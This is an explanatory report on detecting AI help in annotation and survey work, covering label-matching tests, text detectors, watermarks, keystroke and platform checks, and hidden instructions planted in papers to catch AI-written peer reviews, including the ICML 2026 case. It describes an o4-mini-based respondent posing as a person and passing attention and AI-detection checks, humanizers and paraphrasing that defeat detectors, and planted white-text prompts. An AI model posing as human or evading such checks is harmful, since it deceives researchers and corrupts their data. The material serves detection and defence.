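| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The weaker models often disagreed with people, so anyone who copied them looked like a bad worker, which EM is good at detecting. GPT-4's labels were more closely related to people's labels than two experts' labels were to each other. Workers who copied GPT-4 therefore looked good until the new method discounted the answers they shared with the company's own GPT-4 labels.

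An AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify accusing anyone. If the scores of cheats and honest workers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest workers would catch only about 20% of the cheats. The method may perform somewhat better than this, because some of the supposedly honest workers may have been cheating. But the AUC also covers random guessers and majority followers, so it doesn't show how well the method detects AI copying specifically.

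The tests also made the copiers easier to catch than real ones would be, because they copied every answer and used the same model that the company used as its reference. If the company doesn't know which model the copiers used, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score with each candidate model and keeping the lowest. This worked well when the copiers chose between two models and the company had both. Labelling half the items with the model was usually enough to beat the version of the method that ignores the model's answers, so a company doesn't need model labels for the whole dataset.

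All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and three are small enough to run on a laptop. The same version of Mistral 7B was the only model in Nakamura and colleagues' study that failed to reach human levels of agreement. GPT-4 is probably the best guide to current models, and it was the only one of the five to violate the assumption behind the guarantee for naive strategies. On the preference data, after accounting for the company's GPT-4 labels, two GPT-4 copiers' answers were more closely related than two people's (0.26 compared with 0.23, where 0 means unrelated). The method still worked fairly well, perhaps because copiers were a minority and it mostly compared them with honest workers.

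Nobody appears to have repeated these tests with the models of 2026. Honest workers earn points only for agreement that the model's labels don't predict, and there is less of it when the model labels more like people do. Suppose a newer model again calls 100 comments toxic, but two honest workers now both call 90 of them toxic and 4 acceptable, and disagree on the other 6, with each calling 3 of those toxic. Their labels match on 94% of comments, more than before, but one worker's label on one comment would also match the other's label on a different comment 87% of the time. Their score is the difference between these rates, so it falls from 0.22 to 0.07, while a copier's stays at 0. Over 180 comments, the gap between honest workers and copiers shrinks from nearly five standard deviations of an honest worker's score to fewer than three.

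## Detecting AI-written text in answers, critiques and demonstrations

Besides labels, annotators write short rationales for their choices, longer critiques of model responses, and demonstrations for a model to imitate. Unlike labels, this text has a writing style, so a detector can examine its wording without the investigator having to guess which model the annotator copied.

However, the wording doesn't show whether the judgment came from a person or an AI. An annotator who asks a chatbot which response is better and then explains the choice in their own words produces human text supporting an AI judgment. If the annotator instead forms an opinion and has a chatbot write it up, the text is AI-written but the judgment is human.

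### Classifiers, predictability tests and watermarks

A trained classifier learns from large collections of human and AI texts. It gives each passage a score, usually from 0 to 1, or a verdict such as "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". The makers of Pangram, a commercial classifier, say they reduce false positives by repeatedly finding human texts that resemble AI output and training on those too.

Classifiers can fail on text unlike their training examples. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago evaluation, included an open classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-written.

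Predictability tests need no labelled examples. They use a language model to calculate how probable each word of the passage was, given the words before it. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability of each word

A passage has a perplexity of 4 if a language model gives every word a probability of 0.25, and 20 if it gives every word a probability of 0.05. Language models tend to produce likely words, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the passage. DetectGPT refines this test by making many small changes to the passage and measuring how far its probability falls, because AI text tends to be near a local peak in probability, where most changes lower it. Binoculars compares probabilities from two models. All these tests can mistake plain or formulaic human prose for AI text, and they work best when the scoring model resembles the one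 that wrote the passage.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's provider adds to text as the model generates it. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which each token (a word or part of one) determines a "green" list of candidates for the next token. The model favours green tokens, and the detector counts them. Suppose 50% of the tokens in ordinary text are green by chance, and 75% in watermarked text. A watermarked passage of 300 tokens then has about 225 green tokens instead of 150, which gives a z-score of 8.7, while a watermarked rationale of 30 tokens gives a z-score of only 2.7.

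Watermarks help only if every major provider uses them, because otherwise an annotator can switch to a chatbot that doesn't. Paraphrasing can also make them hard to detect. When Sadasivan and colleagues had another model paraphrase watermarked passages several times, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. They also showed that someone could learn the watermark's pattern by querying the model and then write text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model.

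### Accuracy on unedited text

Commercial detectors are now very accurate on long passages that a chatbot wrote from a simple request. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews and résumés, and had four models write matching passages. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1–3% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3–2.9% of the AI ones. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed 3–37% of the AI ones.

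Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 established authors, and the AI passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition, the models got a short request, such as "write a story about a lost dog". In the other, they imitated a particular author's style after seeing five passages by that author.

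| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, short request | AI passages missed, imitated style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

Scientific writing was the hardest to detect. When Gemini imitated a scientist, Pangram missed 48% of the passages, though the sample contained only 33. An annotator with a few old rationales could similarly ask a chatbot to imitate them.

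Open detectors that test how predictable a text is have become less reliable. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on peer reviews averaging about 350 words. Fast-DetectGPT caught every fully AI-written review by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. When the team used newer models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more varied prompts, Fast-DetectGPT caught only about 70% of the reviews and Binoculars caught about 22%.

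Short texts are also harder to classify. Jabarian and Imas separately examined passages of fewer than 50 words, tuning each detector's threshold to their data. Pooled across genres, their figures imply that Pangram flagged about 1% of human passages and missed 1–4% of AI ones, while GPTZero flagged about 2% and missed 2–16%. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages. There were only about 160 human passages, so a 1% false positive rate represents about two of them, and the true rate could easily be several times higher.

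Detectors disagree more on text from outside the laboratory. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 published articles that Pangram had classed as AI-written, and GPTZero classed 108 of them (22%) as human. How the journalists wrote these articles is unknown, but many may have edited AI drafts, which are missing from test collections of purely human and purely AI text.

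### Polished, translated and disguised text

Saha and colleagues built their collection to cover this middle ground. They started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models produce versions with different amounts of human input. These are the shares that each detector classed as "AI" in the harder part of the collection:

| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
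| By a person | 0% | 1.0% |
| By a person, then polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| By AI, expanding a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| By AI from the paper and a basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The detectors barely distinguish the last two rows, although a person supplied the assessment in one of them. A company that wants an annotator's opinion but doesn't mind if AI phrases it would therefore reject a lot of acceptable work if it relied on these detectors.

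Detectors also have trouble with human writing polished by AI. Suppose 10% of annotators submit critiques written entirely by AI and another 40% use AI to polish their own, as the rules allow. At Pangram's rates, about 11% of the critiques classed as "AI" would come from people who had followed the rules. If the rules ban AI altogether, the company could also act on "Mixed" verdicts, but how much polishing it caught would depend on the detector, since Pangram classed 75% of the polished reviews as "Human" and GPTZero only 11%.

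The 3% figure also depends on careful polishing. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content and discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter. With looser instructions, the models often added new points, and Pangram classed roughly 20% of the polished reviews as "AI". Translation by a language model produced false positive rates similar to those for polishing, but edits like those made by the grammar checker Grammarly did not.

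*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports much higher rates for scientific abstracts lightly edited by AI. Pangram flagged 64% of the AI-edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and GPTZero flagged 38%, though neither flagged any of the originals. Abstracts are short and formulaic, and the study counted any score above 0.5 as a flag, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the "AI" verdicts on peer reviews. But they show that a detector can correctly identify AI involvement without revealing much about its extent.

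*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) measured how this confusion grows as AI edits more of a human draft. A new predictability test distinguished fully AI-written texts from 936 human drafts with an AUC of 0.94. The AUC fell to 0.88 when AI had edited 20–40% of each human draft, and to 0.78 at 60–80%. *MixDetect* (2026) describes newer methods that try to measure the degree of editing or locate the edited words. Pangram 3.0, the version that Saha and colleagues tested, already uses a model trained to estimate how far a text has moved from a human original.

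People who want to evade detection can use "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to look human. The results vary by product. Jabarian and Imas found that in most genres GPTZero missed about half or more of the passages rewritten with StealthGPT, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Saha and colleagues ran fully AI-written reviews through another humanizer, Undetectable AI, and Pangram classed 45% of the results as "AI" and 48% as "Mixed". In the study of abstracts, both detectors missed more than 96% of humanized rewrites.

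Humanizers can also make honest people's writing more likely to be flagged as AI. When Saha and colleagues ran polished human reviews through Undetectable AI, the share that GPTZero classed as "AI" rose from 3% to 66%.

### People as detectors

The survey by Velutharambath and colleagues found that researchers who suspect AI help in crowd work mostly rely on their own sense of AI style. How well this works depends on the reader. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired readers to judge whether nonfiction articles of up to 1,000 words were AI-written, as half of them were. Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones. They did little better than chance, though they were confident in their answers.

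Five people who often used language models for writing did far better. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or humanized. Pangram was the only automatic detector that came close, catching 98–99% of the AI articles with a false positive rate of 2–3%. The five looked for words that models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

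The five were less reliable individually. One wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles as AI-generated. Another caught nearly all the AI articles at first, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model, and none of the o1-pro articles that had been humanized. The sample was also small and selected, since Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. A project manager who uses ChatGPT every day may not be as good at detecting AI text.

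A panel is also expensive. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so five opinions cost $10, while a Pangram check cost about two cents on average in Jabarian and Imas's evaluation. Since a preference label costs a dollar or more, a company could afford a panel only for a few doubtful cases. Short rationales also give readers fewer clues, and nobody has shown that a panel can judge them as accurately as it judges articles.

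### One rationale or fifty

Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that reliable detection would become harder, whatever the method. Their argument uses the total variation distance, TV, between human and AI text. This is the largest possible difference between the probability that a person writes a text of some kind and the probability that the model does. It is 0 if the two write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text. For any detector:

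AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A total variation distance of 0.1 limits the AUC to about 0.6, and a distance of 0.5 limits it to 0.875. The proof also shows that the detection rate can't exceed the false positive rate plus the distance. At a distance of 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of honest rationales can catch at most 11% of AI-written ones.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that an investigator often has more than one text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, keep the same formula but replace TV with the distance between whole sets of n texts. If the texts are independent, this distance approaches 1 exponentially:

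TV_n = 1 − exp(−n × I + o(n))

Here I is the Chernoff information, which measures how quickly evidence accumulates, and o(n) is a correction that becomes relatively unimportant as n grows. The number of texts needed for a given AUC grows in proportion to:

(1 / TV²) × ln(1 / (1 − AUC))

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of texts needed.

Suppose that a detector can use only one clue, such as a particular turn of phrase, which appears in 55% of AI rationales and 45% of human ones. The distance is then 0.1. If all of an annotator's rationales come from the same source and are independent, the best possible results are approximately:

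| How often the clue appears (AI, human) | AUC, one rationale | AUC, fifty rationales | Detection rate, fifty rationales, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 45% | 0.55 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 65%, 35% | 0.65 | over 0.99 | 98% |

Both results are correct. A company may be unable to tell whether an annotator used AI from one rationale but able to tell from fifty, just as engine use in chess is easier to detect from many moves than from one. Having fifty rationales helps less if the annotator used AI for only some of them. If they used AI for a random fifth, the clue in the first row would appear in 47% of the fifty, which is almost indistinguishable from the rate in honest work.

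A person's texts aren't fully independent either. Chakraborty and colleagues show that dependent texts require a larger sample. If an annotator has a writing habit that resembles AI style, it will recur across their rationales, and a detector that treats each rationale as independent evidence will give the wrong answer with increasing confidence. An outdated player rating causes the same problem in detecting cheating at chess.

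The investigator also has to combine the scores properly. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false positives accumulate when applicants submit several essays. The same happens when officials test a chess player after every game.

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested pooling on short answers by comparing people's answers to three surveys from before 2020 with AI versions. The best open detectors had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.93 when a model simply answered each question. They did much worse when a model revised a person's own answers, and averaged an AUC of only 0.61 when an AI agent imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey.

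Scoring each respondent's answers as a set raised that figure from 0.61 to 0.75. The method compares a respondent with as few as five known humans on four measures: the length of the shortest answer, how much the lengths vary, how closely the answers follow the questions, and how many optional questions the respondent answered. In one survey, the agents typically answered ten questions and people answered two. Even so, the method caught only 28% of the agents at a false positive rate of 5%. Wang and colleagues didn't test commercial detectors.

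The prediction that better models would be harder to detect has held only in part. Sadasivan and colleagues supported it by showing that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human text. But the formula also gives the minimum distance between human and AI text for any AUC a detector achieves. Pangram's lowest AUC in the main Chicago evaluation was 0.998, which implies a distance of at least 0.94 between those human and AI passages. Chatbots evidently still have a strong default style, even as they have become more capable. Epoch AI's results suggest that the distance shrinks when a user asks for a particular person's style, which is the situation Sadasivan and colleagues had in mind.

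### Annotators writing in a second language

In 2023 a team led by Weixin Liang found that seven popular detectors misclassified as AI-written more than half of a set of essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one of them flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

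The detectors probably misclassified the TOEFL essays because the wording was predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the TOEFL essays every detector misclassified had unusually low perplexity. Detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified theirs. An annotator could therefore use AI to make their writing less likely to be flagged.

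*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that Turnitin, a company that sells detection software to schools, later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is the vendor's own result, and the gap could still affect annotators, whose rationales are often much shorter than that.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, using records from an editing company where one of the three researchers works. On manuscripts from 2018–2022, which they treated as free of AI, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the simplest predictability tests. Binoculars caught few of the AI-written reviews in Saha and colleagues' study, however, so its low false positive rate doesn't necessarily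 make it a good detector.

Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. Detectors therefore respond to style even when the author and content stay the same, and no single adjustment would correct for second-language writing. The study had no native-speaking comparison group and did not test commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas report results by genre, and Epoch AI used well-known authors, so neither evaluation shows how Pangram or GPTZero treats short rationales by non-native annotators. A company could check this by running its detector on text that such annotators wrote under supervision.

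### Which alignment data is long enough

Demonstrations of several hundred words and critiques about as long as a peer review best match the conditions in which detectors have been tested. At these lengths, a good commercial detector should catch most text that an annotator pasted unchanged from a chatbot. It will be less reliable mainly on text that mixes human and AI writing or has been deliberately disguised. Answers of about 80 to 130 words, the average lengths of the product and restaurant reviews in the Chicago evaluation, are still long enough for Pangram, but the other detectors make somewhat more errors on them.

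A rationale of one or two sentences is too short for most of these tools. Pangram's results on passages under 50 words are promising, but the sample was small and included no annotators' rationales. A company should therefore pool many rationales from the same annotator before drawing any conclusion.

Critiques often quote the AI-written response they discuss, so the investigator should remove quotations before running a detector. The Chicago and Epoch AI evaluations covered only prose, so their error rates don't apply to demonstrations that consist mostly of code or mathematics.

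## Timing, keystrokes, recordings and planted instructions

A single click or a one-sentence rationale contains little evidence of AI help, but a record of how the annotator produced it may contain more. Annotators usually work in a web browser, where the page can log when they copy, paste, type or switch to another tab. These logs, called process traces, can link AI help to particular items, which a match rate can't. In the earlier example, an annotator who copies a fifth of 180 comparisons into a chatbot matches the reference model on 70% of items instead of 65%. That difference proves nothing, but the log may contain 36 copying events.

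### Time, pasting and tab switches

The survey by Velutharambath and colleagues found that researchers often treat fast work as a sign of AI help. But in Xu and Malkin's survey about drones, suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else. The gap could be due to chance or to differences between platforms, since most of the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk. Still, a filter that removed the fastest participants would probably have missed most of the suspected users.

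A very short completion time shows that someone can't have read the material. Two responses of 300 words each take 90 seconds to read at 400 words a minute, so an annotator who chooses between them after 20 seconds hasn't read both. But the annotator may have guessed without using AI.

More elaborate timing evidence has also proved inconclusive. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* comes from a team that had earlier suggested, from the pattern of response times in one of its Prolific datasets, that bots had taken part. After another researcher's critique, the team accepted that the pattern wasn't enough to establish this.

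Pasting is better evidence, though honest people do it too. About 31% of participants in Xu and Malkin's study copied or pasted something at least once, so the study's test for copied questions and pasted answers ignored passages of fewer than ten words. The content of pasted text can also suggest AI use. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button on ChatGPT's website, and deleted those words before submitting.

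Nobody knows which participants used AI, so the accuracy of the criteria for suspecting them hasn't been measured. Xu and Malkin could only compare the criteria with another imperfect method, in which two researchers judged by eye whether the answers looked AI-written. Of the participants whose answers did, 80% had also pasted suspiciously or admitted using AI. Another 11 participants had pasted suspiciously or admitted using AI, but their answers looked human-written.

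Tab switches are much weaker evidence, because people also leave a page to read a message or look up a word. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who left the survey at least as many times as it had open-ended questions. This rule agreed with their other criteria for 79.9% of participants. But those criteria marked only 46 of the 199 participants as suspicious, so a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 77%.

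An annotator who chooses from fixed labels has nothing to paste into the page, so if they consult a chatbot in another tab, the log can show only that they copied the item and switched tabs. An honest annotator might do the same to check a fact. If they consult the chatbot on a phone, the log shows only a pause.

Some researchers disable pasting to discourage AI use. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, about a third of the researchers who had seen AI responses and taken precautions had disabled it. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that this also removes one of the main signs of AI use, and Xu and Malkin recommend leaving pasting enabled, partly because they got poor answers when they blocked it. A page that blocks pasting can still record the attempts, but someone whose first attempt fails may retype the next answer, and an investigator then loses the clearest evidence.

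### Keystrokes and mouse movements

Typing rhythm can show that a text was retyped. People who are composing pause, correct themselves and type in bursts, while people copying a finished text have less to decide. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) reports that these patterns can reliably distinguish copying from drafting, but the study it cites was still in preparation. It also describes using keystrokes to check whether the same person typed two essays.

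Xu and Malkin found nothing suspicious in their participants' typing, and doubted that anyone would retype a chatbot's answer, because retyping saves no time. Their reasoning is plausible for a short answer about drones, but less so for a critique of a long technical response, because the critique may take half an hour to work out and only a few minutes to retype.

Keystrokes are more useful against AI agents that fill in the page themselves. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested 12 checks on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. The best check looked for unusually fast or even typing, too few keystrokes for the length of the text, and unnatural pasting. It flagged none of the people and all of the commercial agents that had simple instructions. With no false alarms among 211 people, the false positive rate is probably below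 1.4%, at least for people typing under supervision. Someone who dictates answers at home could produce text with very few keystrokes and be mistaken for an agent.

The check caught only 63% of surveys completed by the agent ChatGPT Atlas with some help from a person. The researchers warn that their tests may also miss people who use AI only to improve their own answers. One expert, who knew all the tests in advance, built an agent that the tests never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. The researchers take this as a sign that such agents aren't worth using, but a specialist who earns more than ten dollars per prompt could still profit from one.

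### Platform authenticity checks

Prolific offers researchers two automatic checks, one for people who use a chatbot to answer free-text questions and one for agents that complete whole studies. According to Prolific's help page *What are authenticity checks?*, both analyse behaviour rather than the wording of the answers.

In *Authenticity checks*, Gordon (2026) reports that the chatbot check examines more than 15 behaviours, including pasting and tab switching. It has a false positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7%, meaning that 98.7% of the people it flags did use AI. These are Prolific's own figures, and *What is an authenticity check?*, an older help page from the company, says they come from internal testing.

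The two figures don't reveal how many AI users the check misses. If b is the share of AI-aided responses in the test and d is the detection rate, then:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × 0.006) = 0.987

The detection rate was about 46% if half of the test responses were aided, and about 91% if a third were. Because the detection rate can't exceed 100%, at least 31% of the test responses must have been aided. A smaller share of flags will be correct in studies where fewer people use AI. If 8% of participants use it, as Xu and Malkin estimated for Prolific, between 87% and 94% of flags would be correct, assuming a detection rate between 46% and 100%. If 2% do, between 61% and 77% would be correct.

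The chatbot check covers only free text, so it doesn't work on labels. Prolific also advises against it for very short answers, which include many rationales. The agent check covers every type of question, but Prolific advises against it in studies that require accessibility tools.

In the company's test of the agent check, which made no mistakes, Gordon also tried other methods on the same people and agents:

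| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's agent check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Questions that should be too hard for people | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |

Mouse tracking worked because people moved the mouse about 85 times per page, while most agents moved it only 6 to 10 times. A cutoff based on these counts would need adjusting for each survey, and probably for a labelling page with a single button.

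*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding* independently supports some of the table. It also found reCAPTCHA useful, but unlike Gordon, it found that a question too hard for people to answer was one of the best tests, so the choice of question matters. It didn't test Prolific's own checks.

### Why attention checks no longer work

An attention check is a question with an obvious correct answer, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree". About 60% of the researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had taken precautions against AI used attention checks. But *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers invented these checks to catch people who weren't reading.

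Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, measured how often an AI passes attention checks. Westwood built an AI respondent around OpenAI's o4-mini. For each survey, a program gave the model an invented person's age, education, income and other details, along with the answers so far. The model chose each answer, and the program entered it with simulated reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The AI respondent took 20 published attention checks 300 times each and made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

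It also evaded detection by questions designed to expose an AI. When one question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It declined 97.7% of tasks that few people could do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

Passing an attention check is therefore no longer evidence that a person answered, and removing everyone who fails can raise the share of AI respondents. In Gordon's comparison, 86% of people passed. At that rate, if agents like Westwood's made up 5% of a sample, they would make up about 5.8% of those who passed. Gordon's agents passed less often, at 68%, mainly because of one that Prolific had built. The checks still help find careless people, but they are almost useless against an annotator who consults a chatbot, because that annotator reads the page and can answer the check unaided.

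Open-ended checks may work better, since the wording of the answer is also some evidence. When Xu and Malkin asked what shape a red ball is, 80% of suspected AI users called it a sphere or spherical, while 69% of the others wrote "round" or "circle".

A plain request not to use AI can also stop some commercial agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three of them attempt the drone survey. Gemini's agent refused every time. Claude's completed 17 of 30 attempts at the ordinary version but none of 30 when the survey asked participants not to use AI, while Perplexity's completions fell from 21 to 7. Across all versions, the agents disclosed AI help in 61 of the 63 surveys they finished. Westwood's results show that such disclosure is unreliable once someone instructs a model to pose as a person.

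### Recordings and supervised rooms

A screen recording shows what is on the annotator's screen, including a chatbot in another window. Xu and Malkin suggest recording as a last resort. They also propose that platforms offer locked-down browsers like those used in online exams, which block other programs and websites. Neither method shows what the annotator does on a phone.

Supervision covers more than recordings do. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, say that live video sessions with spoken answers offer the highest level of verification but take a lot of staff time. A room where an invigilator collects phones, as at serious chess tournaments, is stricter still. None of these works measured how much AI use recordings or supervision prevent. For a company that buys thousands of labels, supervision is probably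 most useful for a small sample, which can provide the honest match rates and writing samples that other tests need.

Recording people at home can capture private messages, passwords and other members of the household. The *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends that keystroke logs record only input patterns, such as whether someone typed or pasted, and never anything sensitive. This protects participants, but Xu and Malkin found the words "Ask ChatGPT" only because they had saved the pasted text.

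Researchers can get consent for recording participants more easily than for the purpose of the recording. Xu and Malkin told participants in the consent form that they would record typing, clicks, mouse movements and internet addresses. They described the study as being about attitudes to technology and survey participation, because revealing that they were looking for AI use might have changed how people behaved. An annotation company has less reason to be vague about the purpose, because it usually wants to deter AI use as well as measure it.

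### Planted instructions

Process traces can show that an annotator left the page, but not what they did next. A planted instruction gives more direct evidence that an AI model read the task. The investigator hides an instruction in the material, for example in white letters on a white background. It tells any language model to include a particular phrase in its answer. A person doesn't notice the instruction, but a model that receives the whole document may follow it, and the phrase then appears in the submitted work.

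In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed a version with a controlled false positive rate. For each paper, they randomly drew a marker from a long list. One kind of marker was an invented citation that combined one of 9,999 common surnames with a year from 2014 to 2024, giving 109,989 possibilities. They hid an instruction for the model to open its review with that citation.

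The random draw protects honest reviewers. Even if a reviewer happens to open with a citation from the list, the chance that it is the one hidden in that paper is 1 in 109,989. That chance is the same for every writing style, so people who write in a second language, or whose prose resembles a chatbot's, face no extra risk, which no detector that examines style can guarantee.

A conference has to check thousands of reviews, so Rao and colleagues limit the chance of wrongly flagging even one. Dividing the permitted rate by the number of tests, as exam investigators can, doesn't work here. For 10,000 reviews and a permitted rate of 1%, the chance of a false flag on each review would have to be one in a million or less. A list of 109,989 citations can't achieve that, so the test would never flag anyone. Rao and colleagues instead count how often any marker from the list appears in any review,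 before checking which ones they had hidden. If N is that count and W is the number of markers on the list, then for honest reviews:

chance of any false flag ≤ N / W

With 109,989 citations on the list, up to 1,099 honest reviews could open with one of them, and the chance of any false flag would still be below 1%. If too many reviews open with a listed citation, the method excludes some reviews or markers until the chance of a false flag is within the limit.

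In the best combination, white text in the paper requested an invented citation, which appeared in 98.6% of the reviews written by models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than 94% of the marked reviews kept the marker after another model paraphrased them. The test raised no false alarms on over 10,000 reviews of papers without hidden text.

### The ICML 2026 case

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid an instruction in every submitted paper. The instruction was to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Some reviewers were barred from using language models at any stage, and all the reviewers under this rule had either chosen it or said they would accept it.

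*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 795 reviews by 506 of these reviewers contained the phrases. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer was only commenting on the hidden text. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of the 506 were the designated reviewers for papers of their own. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that breaking the policy could lead to rejection.

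The organisers put the chance of even one false match at 0.0001. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The list contains about 14.5 billion possible pairs of phrases. An honest review that happened to include ten phrases from the list would contain 45 of these pairs, so its chance of containing the hidden pair would be 45 in 14.5 billion. Across 40,000 such reviews, the chance of any false match would be about 0.00012.

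A match is therefore very strong evidence that AI output entered the review, but it doesn't show how much of the review the AI wrote. Agarwal and colleagues say they aren't judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, so at least that share broke the rules. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. But the method was public for almost the whole review period, and it mainly caught reviewers who uploaded the paper and pasted the result. Only 51 of the 506 reviewers had matches in more than half of their reviews. If the others had pasted AI output into every review, most of them would also have had matches in more than half, so they probably used AI on only some papers or edited out some of the markers.

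NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), one reviewer found the same instruction in all four papers she had to review. If NeurIPS used identical phrases throughout, Rao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because an honest reviewer who tends to use those phrases could be flagged repeatedly. Another reviewer, Sören Auer, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He also objected that setting such a trap presumes bad faith and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews pasted from AI tools.

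### Hidden instructions for labels

Labels are hard to test because nobody knows how often an honest annotator would match the reference model. Planted instructions could also solve this problem. For each pair of responses, a company could toss a coin to decide whether to hide an instruction to choose A or one to choose B. Honest annotators who never see the instruction would choose the response it names half the time on average, whatever their taste and however closely they agree with AI models.

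Suppose a model follows the planted instruction 80% of the time and otherwise matches the coin by chance, so that copied labels match it 90% of the time. Over 100 pairs, an honest annotator would match about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5, and someone who copied every label would match about 90 times, a z-score of 8. If someone copied a random fifth of the labels, the test would need about 980 pairs to reach a z-score of 5, compared with about 2,300 for the ordinary test.

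*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding* found that a hidden instruction to choose an unlikely option was one of its five effective tests for agents, but none of these studies tried the idea on preference labels. Because the coin often contradicts the model's own preference, any copied label that the company failed to catch would be worse than ordinary AI output. The company would therefore have to limit the instructions to a sample of items and discard the labels for those items. The test also works only if the model receives the page's hidden text, which it won't if the annotator describes the two responses to a chatbot on a phone. Developers also train their models to ignore hidden instructions, because attackers use them to hijack AI systems, and this training would make the test weaker too.

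## Moving from a suspicious score to a decision about a person

Even a very accurate test can lead a company to make a bad decision about a flagged person, because the chance that that person cheated also depends on how common cheating was among the people tested.

Regan explains this to chess officials with a medical example. Suppose a test is 99.9% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, the one who is ill tests positive, but so do about 10 who are healthy. The odds are therefore about 10 to 1 that someone who tests positive is healthy.

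The cheating rate in chess played in person is also roughly one in 10,000, but Regan estimates that it is about one in 50 online. At that rate, an equally accurate test of 10,000 players would correctly flag about 200 and wrongly flag about 10, so about 95% of those flagged would be guilty.

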